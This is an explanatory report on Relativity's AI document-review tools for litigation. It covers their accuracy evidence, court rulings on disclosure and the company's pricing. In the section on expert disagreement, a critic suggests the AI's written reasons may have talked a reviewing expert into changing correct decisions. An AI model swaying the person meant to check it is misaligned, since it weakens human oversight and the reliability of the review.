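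Relativity tests a new model before it moves customers over, which partly explains why older ones stay in service. It also changes its hidden instructions to the models from time to time. After either kind of update, customers may get different results even if they have not changed their prompt criteria. That is awkward for lawyers in the middle of a long review, who may have to show a court that they treated the first and last documents alike. The software records which version of the tool ran each job, so they can at least see when something changed.

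The platform sends the text of client documents to AI models on Azure, which may process it in a different region from the one where the client stores its data. Text stored in Brazil or South Africa is processed in the European Union, and text stored in Hong Kong or South Korea is processed in Japan. US customers' text stays in the United States. The stored copy remains where the client put it, but a client whose contracts or local laws restrict transfers would need to check the processing location as well.

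Relativity says nobody uses this data to train or improve third parties' models. In an earlier version of its documentation for aiR for Review, it also promised that Azure OpenAI keeps nothing from the documents and that Relativity does not use them to train other generative models of its own. These are the company's own assurances, and a law firm would want them in its contract.

Even so, some information can carry over between one client's cases. Relativity's *aiR for Privilege* describes a tool that retains an understanding of privilege specific to an organisation, so that it treats the organisation's documents consistently across cases. A company can then avoid identifying its lawyers again in every lawsuit, but an early mistake about who counts as a lawyer could spread to later cases unless someone corrects it.

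### Privilege, case strategy and data breaches

Privilege often depends on who wrote a message and why, as well as on its words. The privilege tool therefore combines a language model with graphs of who communicates with whom, which help it identify the people involved. For each document, it returns a decision, the reasons for it, quoted passages and more than 20 other pieces of information. It also drafts a description for the privilege log, the list of documents that a party withholds. The recipient's identity would be an important clue in the sales director's email asking a lawyer whether Holt could end the contract. But identity alone can mislead, because lawyers also give business advice, which privilege does not normally protect.

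aiR for Case Strategy, which Relativity launched in January 2026, helps after the lawyers have found the important documents. It extracts facts from documents and witness transcripts, puts them in order of time and drafts summaries. For Holt, it might place the Bluebird email two months before the company told Calder that it had made no decision. A timeline like this is useful only if the underlying review found both messages, and lawyers still have to judge whether an inference from the dates is fair.

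aiR for Data Breach Response became generally available in March 2026, as Relativity announced at Legalweek. It looks for personal and health information in stolen files, links each item to a person and produces a single list of the people who may need a warning. The linking is harder than it sounds. One file may contain "Maria Lopez" and a date of birth, while another has "M. Lopez-Ruiz" and a medical diagnosis. If the software wrongly treats them as two people, the company may send two letters. If it wrongly merges two people, one of them may never hear about the breach.

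In September, Relativity renamed its platform from RelativityOne to Relativity aiR, which it said unified the platform and its AI under one name (Relativity, 2026). Its manuals now use the name "aiR Review" for the review tool and shorten the names of other tools to "Privilege", "Case Strategy" and "Assist". The older names still appear in some documentation and contracts.

### Asking questions with aiR Assist

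In June, Relativity (2026) made aiR Assist generally available. Lawyers can type a question such as "Who decided to end Calder's contract?" and get an answer with links to its source documents. The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant passages and then gives them to a language model.

Before anyone asks a question, an administrator selects a set of documents, and the software divides their text into short passages and builds a searchable index. When a lawyer types a question, a language model checks whether the tool should answer it and writes one or more search queries. The software runs these against the index and sends the closest passages, along with the question, to the model, which writes the answer. Relativity's *Assist (aiR Assist)* says that each answer draws only on documents that the user has permission to see, so two lawyers on the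 same case can get different answers.

Each index holds up to 300,000 documents, and a workspace can have five indexes, for a total of 1.5 million documents. But ComplexDiscovery's *Relativity puts a chatbot on the matter record* (2026) points out that a user has to choose one index before asking a question. With Holt's one million documents spread over four indexes, a lawyer would have to ask the same question four times and combine the answers.

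Relativity says that Assist does not review each document individually, as aiR for Review does, or perform "find everything" searches. Suppose that 6,000 of Holt's emails concern the decision to drop Calder, and that Assist passes 40 passages to the model. The model's answer can draw on at most 40 of those emails, less than 1%. This may be enough to name the person who made the decision, but Holt could not use it to give Calder every relevant email.

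A lawyer can open the cited emails to check whether they support the answer, but the citations won't include any email that the search missed. If the lawyer asks whether anyone at Holt tried to keep the decision from Calder, the search might miss the Bluebird email because it never mentions Calder by name. The AI could then wrongly answer that the documents contain no sign of concealment. Relativity's *Frequently asked questions* recommends specific questions with several alternative terms, which reduces the risk but helps little with a code name that nobody knows.

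Some gaps arise earlier, because Assist skips any document with more than 5 megabytes of text and does not list it among the errors. It also cannot use scanned pages without OCR, and it searches in English unless the user tells it otherwise, so a question in English may miss emails in German. These gaps matter most when the answer is "no", because a lawyer may conclude that the evidence does not exist when Assist has only failed to find it.

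Unlike aiR for Review, Assist can combine passages from several documents. For example, it might connect an email about a replacement distributor with a calendar entry for the meeting where Holt chose one. This makes it useful early in a case, when lawyers are learning the names and events they need for their prompt criteria. They can then use aiR for Review to assess the whole collection.

### What claiR is supposed to add

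On 12 August 2026 Relativity announced claiR, a conversational tool designed for practising lawyers rather than the technical specialists who usually run its software. According to LawNext's *Relativity Announces claiR, a Conversational AI for Lawyers* (2026), Relativity says that Assist works on indexed sets of documents, while claiR covers the complete record of a case, including metadata (information about a document, such as its author and date) and the connections between documents.

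Lawyers will also be able to use it to extract information into columns, run ready-made routines for particular legal tasks and draft memos, according to Relativity's *A conversational AI experience, built for lawyers*. Only selected firms have access so far. A&O Shearman, Foley & Lardner and K&L Gates got access first, and Skadden, Latham & Watkins and KPMG were among those that joined in September. The tool is due to become generally available in early 2027.

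Relativity's president, Chris Brown, said in the launch announcement that an answer in claiR "draws on everything in the matter" (Relativity, 2026). This seems unlikely to be literally true, since a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and a case may contain millions of documents. The software probably has to select passages or rely on summaries and labels it prepared earlier. Either approach could work well, but each can leave something out, and Relativity has not explained which it uses.

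ComplexDiscovery found that the company had also not named claiR's model, published its capacity limits or explained how it checks citations. ComplexDiscovery's publisher has a competing interest as chief marketing officer of HaystackID, which sells a similar assistant called CaseBot. But the omissions are easy to verify, and until Relativity discloses this information, outsiders cannot tell how far claiR overcomes the limits of Assist.

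It is also unclear what happens to the conversations. Assist keeps them for as long as the workspace exists unless someone deletes them, while its audit log records that a user asked a question but not the question or the answer. If claiR does the same, Holt's lawyers could build a long record of their suspicions about their own client, and Calder's lawyers might ask a court for it. Holt would probably argue that the law protects its lawyers' preparations for trial, but ComplexDiscovery found no ruling on conversations stored inside an e-discovery platform.

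## How accurate is AI document review?

In the most detailed public test of aiR for Review, the tool found about 88% of the documents an expert judged relevant, while human reviewers working with active learning found 64%. However, about 70% of the documents aiR for Review selected were irrelevant, and two researchers who reanalysed the data concluded that the methods performed about equally well. Much of the dispute is about what these percentages measure.

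### Recall, precision and elusion

Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 documents in a collection are relevant. The software marks 12,000 as relevant and is right about 9,000 of them.

Recall is the share of relevant documents that the review finds, here 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of marked documents that are relevant, here 9,000 out of 12,000, or 75%. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, here 1,000 out of 88,000, or about 1.1%.

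Low recall mainly hurts the side that asked for the documents, because evidence stays hidden. The side producing them is mainly affected by low precision, because its lawyers have to read irrelevant material or hand it over. It is easy to raise one measure if the other is allowed to fall. Software that marked all 100,000 documents as relevant would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%.

Elusion is the easiest of the three to misread. The software missed one relevant document in ten, but its elusion was only 1.1% because most of the documents it discarded were irrelevant.

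### Estimating what a review missed

In a real case nobody knows how many relevant documents exist, so lawyers estimate the number from a sample. They might draw 1,500 of the 88,000 discarded documents at random and read them. If 17 turn out to be relevant, the estimated number missed is

88,000 × 17 / 1,500 ≈ 997

which is very close to the true figure of 1,000. But another random sample could easily have contained 12 relevant documents, or 22. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.7% to 1.8%, so the software may have missed anywhere from roughly 580 to 1,600 documents. If the lawyers already know that it found 9,000, its recall is somewhere between 85% and 94%.

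The uncertainty grows quickly when relevant documents are rare. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 documents are relevant, and the software marks 1,200 documents as relevant, 900 of them correctly. Recall and precision are the same as before. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents would contain one or two relevant ones on average. If it contained two, recall could be anywhere from about 65% to 98%.

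To estimate recall to within five percentage points, lawyers need about 385 relevant documents in their sample. If 3% of a collection is relevant, as in the example of Holt, the manufacturer, they would have to read almost 13,000 randomly chosen documents to find that many, and few published tests use a sample close to that size.

### From keyword searches to computer-assisted review

Long before they used AI, lawyers overestimated their recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested experienced legal staff who knew their documents well. The staff believed that their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20%.

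In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack published evidence that computer-assisted review could be more accurate than lawyers who read every document. They used results from a public research exercise on 569,034 emails, in which at most 1.5% of the emails were relevant to any one request. The computer-assisted reviews ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision.

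Studies like this influenced the courts. In 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Judge Andrew Peck in New York became the first federal judge to approve computer-assisted review. By 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, the same court called a party's right to use it "black letter law", according to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026). No rule sets a minimum recall, but 70% to 75% became widely acceptable in practice.

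### Early tests of language models

In *Beyond the Bar* (2024), Omrani, Yang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 prototype during a live lawsuit with 133,638 documents. They gave the model extracts from the instructions that senior lawyers wrote for human reviewers. It achieved an estimated 96% recall and 60% precision, which the researchers considered competitive with the contract lawyers on the case.

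Seven of the 11 authors worked for Relativity. The senior lawyers who set the correct answers could see the decisions of GPT-4 and the contract lawyers, which may have influenced them. The researchers said that senior lawyers work this way in practice. Not every choice favoured the software, because the researchers gave GPT-4 only the first version of the instructions, while the human team kept learning about the case.

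Keeling, Mangum and colleagues at Redgrave, a law firm that specialises in e-discovery, tested the commercial product in a later study, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*. They ran aiR for Review, which then used GPT-4o, on 1,600 documents from a client's closed regulatory case. Two lawyers who had led the original review divided the documents between them and set the correct answers. The tool achieved 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. An earlier draft of the paper gave recall as 89%.

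Those figures leave out documents the tool marked as borderline. Counting them as relevant raised recall to 96.2% and cut precision to 58.4%. A law firm can therefore get quite different results from the same run, depending on how it treats these documents.

The precision figure would not apply to a typical lawsuit. About 35% of the sample was relevant, and the tool wrongly marked about 8% of the irrelevant documents as relevant. At the same error rates, in a collection where only 3% of documents were relevant, it would mark about three irrelevant documents for every relevant one, and precision would fall to about 24%.

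Other companies report results in the same range. Everlaw's *Am Law 100 Firm Slashed Doc Review Time by Two-Thirds With GenAI* reports 85% recall and 63% precision for Everlaw's own tool on one customer's documents. In a test by the vendor Decover, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 26 of 27 relevant documents but marked 58 of the 100 documents as relevant, according to ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-Document Responsiveness Test, Model Price Did Not Predict Accuracy*. These figures can't be used to rank the products because the tests used different documents and different people decided the correct answers.

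### The opioid test

In June 2026 Redgrave published a direct comparison between aiR for Review and a human team using Relativity's active learning. Both reviewed 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid industry. The standard was difficult because, as Keeling explains in *Results Are In*, a document about selling opioids counted only if it contained evidence that the company had complied with federal requirements, violated them or recklessly disregarded them.

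An expert then read 1,000 randomly chosen documents without seeing the AI's answers and found 73 relevant ones. The table compares both methods with the expert's decisions. The document counts in the first two rows are inferred from the percentages.

| Measure | aiR for Review | Human team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Documents marked relevant, out of 1,000 | 224 | 120 |
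| Recall, with 95% confidence interval | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| Precision, with 95% confidence interval | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Elusion | About 1% | About 3% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The recall intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But Cormack and Grossman (2026) argue in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that the test compared two different tasks. The human team made the final decision on every document that active learning sent it, while aiR for Review made the final decisions itself.

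Active learning had given the reviewers about 97% of the relevant documents, but they rejected roughly a third of those. If the same reviewers had also made the final decisions on aiR's selections, aiR's recall would have been 59.5%, slightly below the 64% for active learning. The test is therefore better evidence about contract lawyers' decisions than about the two kinds of software.

The 97% makes active learning look better than it is, though. By then it had sent the team 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection and too many for a sensible lawyer to hand over unread. aiR for Review reached 88% by selecting less than a quarter. Redgrave's comparison is more practical for a client deciding whether to replace a team of contract lawyers, because the work the client pays for includes the team's mistakes.

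Cormack and Grossman also tested a version of active learning that makes the final decisions itself. They trained it on 2,000 documents that the contract lawyers had coded, and it roughly matched aiR for Review. At 50 documents an hour, that coding would take 40 hours. They developed this method, so they also have a stake in the result, but the result suggests that much of the time saving is possible without a language model.

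Relativity most prominently advertises the time saving, which *Putting Gen AI to the Test* gives as a "98% reduction in review hours". The 18 hours behind that figure do not include time for a person to read the selected documents. Across the whole collection, aiR for Review would have selected about 10,000 documents, which would take roughly 200 hours to read at 50 an hour. That would reduce the saving to about 80%, which is still large.

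Keeling acknowledges the low precision but says that precision tends to fall under any method when relevant documents are rare. Cormack and Grossman answer that the reviews in the 2009 research exercise behind their earlier study reached at least 67% precision with far fewer relevant documents. Precision does depend on how common relevant documents are, but that alone cannot explain 29% precision. The unusually strict legal standard probably also made this test harder.

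Relativity calls the study independent. Cimplifi took part in it, and Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company as "neutral". Redgrave also gave its data to outside researchers, who used it to criticise the study. But Redgrave has kept its instructions to the AI confidential, so nobody else can repeat the aiR half of the test exactly.

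### When the experts disagree

The human team had checked its work in the usual way, by sampling the documents it had set aside. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, this check put recall at 100% when the true figure was 64%, because it could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. A check on AI review can fail in the same way if it leaves out some of the people or steps involved.

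The expert was not a perfect standard either. Redgrave later showed him the AI's reasons for 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the AI had marked relevant. He changed ten to relevant. Keeling presents this as a benefit of combining people with AI, since the expert mostly kept his original decisions. Cameron objects that the AI may just have talked him into the changes, since no second expert checked them and nobody tested whether the AI could also talk him out of correct decisions.

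Researchers measure agreement between two reviewers by dividing the number of documents both marked relevant by the number at least one marked relevant. In the earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, this overlap was between 0.16 and 0.35 for different professional reviewers. If two lawyers each mark 100 documents relevant and their overlap is 0.35, they agree on only about 52, so either lawyer would have a recall of about 52% by the other's standard.

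The same reviewer can also make different decisions at different times. When a state archivist reviewed emails again more than two years later, the overlap with his earlier decisions was between 0.60 and 0.81. So even an excellent tool is unlikely to match one person's decisions perfectly, and a difference of a few points between two products may mean nothing.

In the opioid test, the human team's overlap with the expert was 0.32, and aiR for Review's was 0.28 at the setting that produced 88% recall. That setting counted borderline documents and failed analyses as relevant. When the researchers counted only documents the AI had firmly marked relevant, its overlap rose to 0.42, higher than the human team's.

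### Instructions and difficult files

In their study of the regulatory case, Keeling and colleagues found that aiR for Review relied too heavily on certain industry terms and revised the instructions twice before the main run. HaystackID's *Tuning GenAI Based Systems to Enhance Doc Review* (2025) reports that results also depend on which analysis mode a lawyer chooses. A published accuracy figure therefore depends partly on the skill of the people who wrote the instructions.

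Relativity responds that tests before a full run let lawyers estimate recall, precision and elusion. Not every team runs these tests. EDRM's case study *Practical Testing for Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI Review* describes a team that sorted documents by legal issue and skipped formal validation because it would have taken too long for nine issues. That was reasonable for organising its own documents, but it would be harder to defend for deciding what the other side receives.

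Unusual files are a harder problem. Keeling and colleagues left out about 6% of the documents because they had too much extracted text, too little, or none. Another 16 documents failed during the main run, and nine of those were relevant. A recall figure for the documents that the software can read doesn't count relevant documents among the rest.

The tool also performed poorly when the information it needed was not in the text. It could not detect whether someone had ticked a box on a form. For one issue limited to 2023, it found every relevant document but had a precision of only 18%, because it could not use the files' dates and included documents from other years. The lawyers gave up on testing one set of work papers, partly because the tool could not connect them with their cover pages.

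A practitioner writing for Relativity says that generative AI can review images without first converting them to text. Newer models can do this, but the version Keeling and colleagues tested worked only on extracted text. They suggest filtering by date first, or combining each cover page with its document. Relativity has added newer models since then, so the same test might give better results today.

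### Evidence on privilege

Keyword lists find most privileged documents but also flag many that are not privileged. In *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019), a list of terms found 94.74% of the privileged documents (recall), but only 20.39% of the documents it flagged were privileged (precision). Words beginning with "client" appeared in more than 400,000 documents that were not privileged.

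Language models may do better, but there is less public evidence on privilege than on relevance. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 9B, which can run on a consumer's computer, on a privilege that lets US agencies withhold their internal deliberations. The best of eight prompting methods, which used step-by-step reasoning and examples of earlier mistakes, had higher recall than older classifiers and came close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. But this privilege differs from attorney-client privilege, and the model judged single sentences rather than whole documents.

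Relativity's *Calculate accuracy* explains how customers can measure the performance of the company's privilege tool on their own documents. It correctly warns that the effective sample is smaller than the one they draw. If a sample of 1,500 documents contains 60 privileged ones, the estimate of recall is based on only those 60. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) says an older type of classifier may be cheaper when lawyers do not need written reasons for each decision.

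### Customer stories and written answers

Relativity's customer stories often use simpler measures. In one, Relativity reports that checkers overturned 7.9% of aiR's decisions and 16.4% of human reviewers' decisions, and that the AI review took nine working days instead of 17. The customer compared two nearly identical cases, so differences between the documents may explain part of the gap.

The overturn rate is also a poor measure of how much relevant evidence a review finds. If 3% of a collection is relevant, a tool that marked every document irrelevant would be wrong only 3% of the time. Its overturn rate would be lower than that of either review in the customer story, even though its recall would be zero.

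None of these tests covers the timelines, summaries and answers that Relativity's newer tools generate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) treats e-discovery as a narrow exception among legal uses of AI because researchers have accumulated evidence about it. Lawyers can count correct yes-or-no decisions, but summaries are harder to score because two good summaries of the same case may have almost no sentences in common. High recall for aiR for Review is therefore not evidence that aiR Assist answers questions accurately.

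### What courts ask lawyers to disclose

At the start of 2026, US courts had not decided whether lawyers could leave the final decision on relevance to generative AI, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights*. But in November 2025, the two sides in *EEOC v. Tesla* had already proposed a protocol that named generative AI as a review method, according to TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025).

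A federal court in California issued the first important ruling on Relativity's tool on 30 June 2026, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn had disclosed that it was using 25 search terms to narrow the collection, then letting Relativity aiR make the final decisions while people checked samples. Neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned whether AI could make those decisions. Baker McKenzie's *Early court approval for AI document review* (2026) describes the case as a sign that courts are accepting such tools and focusing on how lawyers use them.

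The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to run the tool on all the files it had collected from its staff, without first filtering them by search terms. The court refused because processing several terabytes would have been a substantial burden. This is a sensible limit on cost, but filtering first lowers recall. If search terms keep 80% of the relevant documents and the AI finds 88% of those, the whole process finds about 70% of the relevant documents.

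The court also refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, saying the plaintiffs first had to identify a specific deficiency in what they had received. That protects companies from long disputes about method, but it makes deficiencies harder for the other side to identify, since an elusion estimate is one of the few ways to discover that documents are missing.

Two days later, another judge in the same district took a different approach in *FTC v. Uber*, ordering Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked irrelevant. That case involved an older form of computer-assisted review. Berman and colleagues think the difference may depend on what the parties had agreed beforehand. They also note that courts have not settled whether lawyers must disclose their instructions to the AI or the reasons it writes for its decisions.

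Parties can agree to disclose more. In *James v. Cerebras*, a judge approved a protocol on 7 July that requires a record of how lawyers revised their prompts, a sample of discarded documents at a 95% confidence level, and a maximum elusion of 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). On the podcast *Meet and Confer*, the e-discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger said she would never have agreed to those terms.

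The elusion limit is less strict than it sounds. The human team in the opioid test would have met it while missing more than a third of the relevant documents. In a collection where 3% of documents are relevant, a party could discard everything unread and still meet the limit. A minimum recall would protect the other side better, though proving that a review met it would often require a much larger sample.

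## How does Relativity earn its money?

Relativity charges customers mainly by the amount of data they keep on its cloud platform. It also sells some tools separately and supports Relativity Server, an older version that customers or their service providers run on their own machines. The company has not published its revenue or its current price per gigabyte.

### Paying by the gigabyte

According to Relativity's pricing page, customers can pay as they go or get a lower rate by committing to a volume of data for one or three years, with no per-user fee. The subscription covers processing, review and the main AI tools, while translation, legal holds, data breach response and a tool for public records requests cost extra. The page gives no dollar rates. *All Relativity Plans & Pricing* on CostBench, a site that tracks software prices, lists only "Contact Sales" for the platform as of October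 2026.

Under the rules in Relativity's *Cost Explorer*, the software adds up the data in all of a customer's active workspaces each day, and Relativity charges for the highest daily total of the month. A law firm that starts June with 400 gigabytes, adds 600 on 10 June and deletes those 600 two days later would pay for 1,000 gigabytes for the month. Customers can move little-used cases into "cold storage", but a case that spends only part of the month there still counts as active.

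The company arrived at this structure in stages. In 2019 it cut its data fees by up to 50%, according to Legal IT Professionals' *Relativity Brings Reduced Data Fees, Unlimited Analytics*, and a year later it added the pay-as-you-go plan. In 2022 it included user fees in the data rate. Gamson, the chief executive at the time, explained in *Announcing a New RelativityOne Subscription Plan* that user fees discouraged customers from using the platform for work such as investigations and data breaches, which can involve many more people than a typical lawsuit. Service providers could keep the old plan, so some may still pay per user.

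One of the few public prices comes from a company that hosts Relativity for others. Sky Discovery's *Standard Rates* (2026), a price list on a British government marketplace, lists a charge of £30 per gigabyte to process data. Hosting costs £10 per gigabyte a month for up to 500 gigabytes, plus £75 a month for each user. A case with 400 gigabytes and ten users would cost £12,000 to process and £4,750 a month to host, before tax. These prices cover Sky Discovery's own hosting as well as the software, so they do not show how much Relativity receives.

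### AI in the standard price

In October 2025 Relativity said it would stop charging separately for aiR for Review and its privilege tool. In a July press release, Relativity (2026) said the change took effect in October 2025, but in March the company had said it was still coming in April. April 2026 is more likely, because the company announced the plan in October.

aiR Assist was also due to be included in the standard price by the end of June, and aiR for Case Strategy was added on 1 July. Nine months earlier, Saunders had told reporters that Case Strategy was not yet good enough to include, according to Above the Law's *Relativity Offers Key AI Products at No Extra Charge* (2025).

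The standard price covers only limited use of AI. According to Relativity's manual, a tool usually uses one "aiR Unit" each time it analyses a document. Analysing the same document twice uses two units, and a failed analysis uses none. Contracts set thresholds, and Relativity's billing system counts documents above the threshold as billable, at least for Case Strategy. Relativity also reserves the right to queue or restrict AI jobs when capacity is short. The pricing page ties the AI to a customer's "committed data volume", so it is unclear what pay-as-you-go customers get.

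When Relativity sold AI by the document, customers paid more as they used it more. Now that AI is bundled, heavier use below the threshold brings in no extra revenue, so Relativity absorbs the cost of the language models it uses through Microsoft.

All prices and costs in this example are invented. Holt, the manufacturer from the earlier example, keeps one million documents, totaling 250 gigabytes, on the platform. It pays $12 per gigabyte a month, or $36,000 a year. Storage and support cost Relativity $9,000 a year, and each AI analysis costs it one cent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after these direct costs. Before the change, Holt paid ten cents per analysis and used the AI on only 200,000 documents.

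| Invented case, first year | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sold separately, 200,000 documents | $56,000 | $11,000 | $45,000 | 80% |
| AI bundled, 200,000 documents | $36,000 | $11,000 | $25,000 | 69% |
| AI bundled, all documents checked for relevance | $36,000 | $19,000 | $17,000 | 47% |
| AI bundled, all documents checked for relevance and privilege | $36,000 | $29,000 | $7,000 | 19% |

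The last row is the risky case for Relativity, because a customer who pays nothing extra has little reason to limit usage. A threshold reduces that risk. If Holt's contract included one million units and charged two cents for each additional unit, the privilege check would bring in $20,000 and cost Relativity $10,000, and the margin would recover to 48%.

Relativity's margin also grows the longer Holt's documents stay on the platform, because Holt pays for storage every month but may need each analysis only once. If they stay for three years, revenue reaches $108,000 against costs of $47,000, a margin of 56%. But faster review may let Holt finish the case and remove its data sooner, which would cut the storage fees that now have to cover the cost of the AI.

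Relativity may have given up little AI revenue by bundling its two AI tools. By October 2025, a year after the tools launched, it counted just over 200 customers who had used them. For customers who had never bought AI, bundling adds to Relativity's costs and brings in money only if they store more data or stay longer as a result.

AI use has grown. Brown (2026), in *Reimagining Legal*, reported more than 180 million AI results in 2025, or about 15 million a month, and more than 375 million from January to mid-June 2026, or about 68 million a month. Costs may not have risen as fast, because one document can produce several results and the newer tools may add to the count. But if AI revenue did not grow with use, Relativity's margins probably came under pressure while it was preparing for an IPO.

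### The move from servers to the cloud

Relativity Server customers pay for a licence and for the machines to run it on. Relativity stopped offering Server to new customers in 2021, according to Legal IT Professionals' *Relativity Introduces RelativityOne Redact at Legalweek Year*. In January 2025 the company announced that all new cases would have to go on its cloud platform from 1 January 2028, as LawNext's *Putting a Nail in the Coffin of Its On-Prem Product* (2025) reported.

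Relativity's *Server Support Policy* also bars customers from reusing an old workspace for a new case, which would have been an easy way around the deadline. Existing cases can stay on Server, and Relativity has not set a date for ending all support. But Server now gets only maintenance and security updates, according to Relativity's *Move your e-discovery and investigations to the cloud*, and none of the generative AI review tools run on it. Exceptions are mostly for countries where the cloud platform is not available and local rules require data to stay in the country.

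The move from Server to the cloud is well advanced. More than half of customers used the cloud in 2022. In January 2025, Relativity said more than 75% of its "business" was in the cloud, and a few months later Watts, in *Reach New Heights*, said more than three-quarters of "customers" were. These are different measures, and neither shows how much revenue still comes from Server. The remaining Server customers may also be unusually large or reluctant to move.

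When a customer moves from its own servers to Relativity's hosted service, Relativity collects money the customer used to spend on those servers. Relativity pays part of that money to Microsoft for hosting, so these moves should raise revenue more reliably than profit margins.

*Reality Check* (2026), by the service provider CDS, lists customers' complaints about moving from Server to the cloud, starting with the fear that costs will "explode". CDS explains that Server costs changed little whether a firm had 200 active workspaces or 800, whereas in the cloud every active gigabyte adds to the monthly charge. But CDS says data often shrinks in the move, in some cases from a terabyte to 700 gigabytes, because Server also charges for indexes and other database files. Even with that 30% reduction, the bill rises if the cloud's price per gigabyte is more than 43% higher.

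CDS also describes a client with 750 cases that archived over a third of them and then paid less for hosting. CDS sells migrations, though, and had signed a new agreement with Relativity two weeks before it published the article. Even so, it says only that costs "can" be close to those of Server if customers clear out old data and manage the rest carefully.

Relativity says customers who move off their own servers save on hardware and get better software. It offers them financial incentives, test environments and a programme to help them prepare. Watts says his team has helped more than 500 customers move. But some customers still lose the control over costs they had with their own servers, and rivals see a chance to win them over. QuikData (2026) announced in May that the service provider Sandline had chosen its software as a long-term replacement for Relativity Server.

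### Why service providers matter

Many law firms and companies use Relativity through a service provider and never sign a contract with Relativity itself. The provider buys capacity from Relativity, loads the documents, runs the case and often supplies the reviewers. The client pays the provider, which sets the price.

This arrangement brings Relativity customers that its own sales staff might never reach. Providers that commit to a volume in advance also take on some of the risk of low demand. In 2026 Relativity announced new or expanded agreements with Lineal, Array, CDS, PwC, Alvarez & Marsal, Consilio and ProSearch. Alvarez & Marsal increased its commitment because client demand was rising, according to Relativity (2026). Agreements like these would help a company show investors predictable revenue, although Relativity has not linked them to its IPO or published their value.

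In the Lineal announcement, Relativity (2026) stressed that Lineal would keep "competitive unit economics", meaning that it could still make money on each job while charging clients a competitive price. This hints at what providers want, but bundled AI complicates it, because many providers earn money from human reviewers whose hours the AI is supposed to replace.

In October 2025, Saunders objected to partners "marking up a platform 5X" to preserve the margins they once earned on human review, and then charging $800 an hour for consulting. A provider could fairly reply that clients are also paying for its staff, its expertise and the risk of committing to capacity it may not use. Competition may determine whether such markups last. The day after Relativity announced the bundle, Cimplifi (2025) advertised unlimited use of both tools at a fixed price per gigabyte.

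The providers also have alternatives. Consilio's Relativity operations are among the largest in the world, according to *Consilio and Relativity Reaffirm Partnership, Expanding Client Access to Leading Legal Innovation* (Maharaj, 2026). Consilio renewed its contract for several years in September 2026 and will keep offering Server for new cases until the 2028 deadline. But it also sells its own AI review, has a partnership with Everlaw, and in 2025 added private-cloud software from Reveal, one of Relativity's rivals. In the announcement by Consilio and Reveal, Consilio's chief executive, Andy Macdonald, cited the Server deadline and clients' desire for more control over their costs.

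A provider like this can steer many clients to another platform at once, so losing one is more serious than losing a single law firm. Relativity also tries to reach the clients directly, with a template letter they can send to ask their provider when it will move them to the cloud. The share of Relativity's revenue that passes through its largest providers is unknown. Partners made up 37% of attendees at its 2025 conference and law firms 35%, according to Relativity's *Sponsors*, but attendance is a poor guide to spending.

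### Who uses the platform

Large law firms are Relativity's best-documented customers. When Silver Lake invested in March 2021, Relativity (2021) counted 198 of the 200 highest-earning US firms as customers, 168 of them on its cloud platform. With so few large US firms left to win, growth in that market has to come mainly from selling more to existing customers.

Relativity also sells to companies and government agencies. US Customs and Border Protection had a contract for Relativity's cloud platform worth up to $10.8 million over the four years to September 2025, according to HigherGov's *Relativity One Software-as-a-Service* (2025). The agency then forecast a follow-on contract worth $10 million to $20 million and showed interest in the AI tools. It planned to reserve the contract for small businesses, so a reseller would probably keep part of the money.

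In 2021 Relativity reported more than 300,000 annual users in 49 countries. In June 2026 Brown put the number at 242,000 users in 31 countries, with 370,000 workspaces. This is probably not a real decline, because the 2021 figure covered all of Relativity's software and Brown's seems to cover only its cloud software.

Relativity said in March 2026 that over 55% of incoming data came from outside litigation. This does not show that it earns most of its money outside litigation, because storage fees can depend on how long data stays as well as how much arrives. Suppose a data breach brings in 600 gigabytes that stay for two months, and a lawsuit brings in 400 gigabytes that stay for two years. At an invented rate of $10 per gigabyte a month, the breach accounts for 60% of the incoming data but only $12,000 of the $108,000 in storage fees, or 11%. Extra charges for the breach tool would raise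 that share.

### How far to trust revenue estimates

Online company profiles stand in for the missing accounts, but they are often unreliable. One, titled *Relativity*, presents the 2021 user count as current and dates what appears to be Silver Lake's 2021 investment to 2023. It also attributes 145 billion files to the cloud platform, but that figure is from 2021 and covers all of Relativity's software. Watts counted nearly 26 billion documents on the cloud platform in 2025. Given these errors, any revenue estimate from the profile deserves little weight.

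Artificial Lawyer's *Relativity Launches Rel Labs* (2025) reports that Relativity planned to spend more than $170 million on research and development in 2025, which is the best public clue to its revenue. If that spending was 20% to 35% of revenue, the company's revenue was roughly $490 million to $850 million. But those percentages are assumptions, and a company rebuilding its product around AI might spend a larger share than usual.

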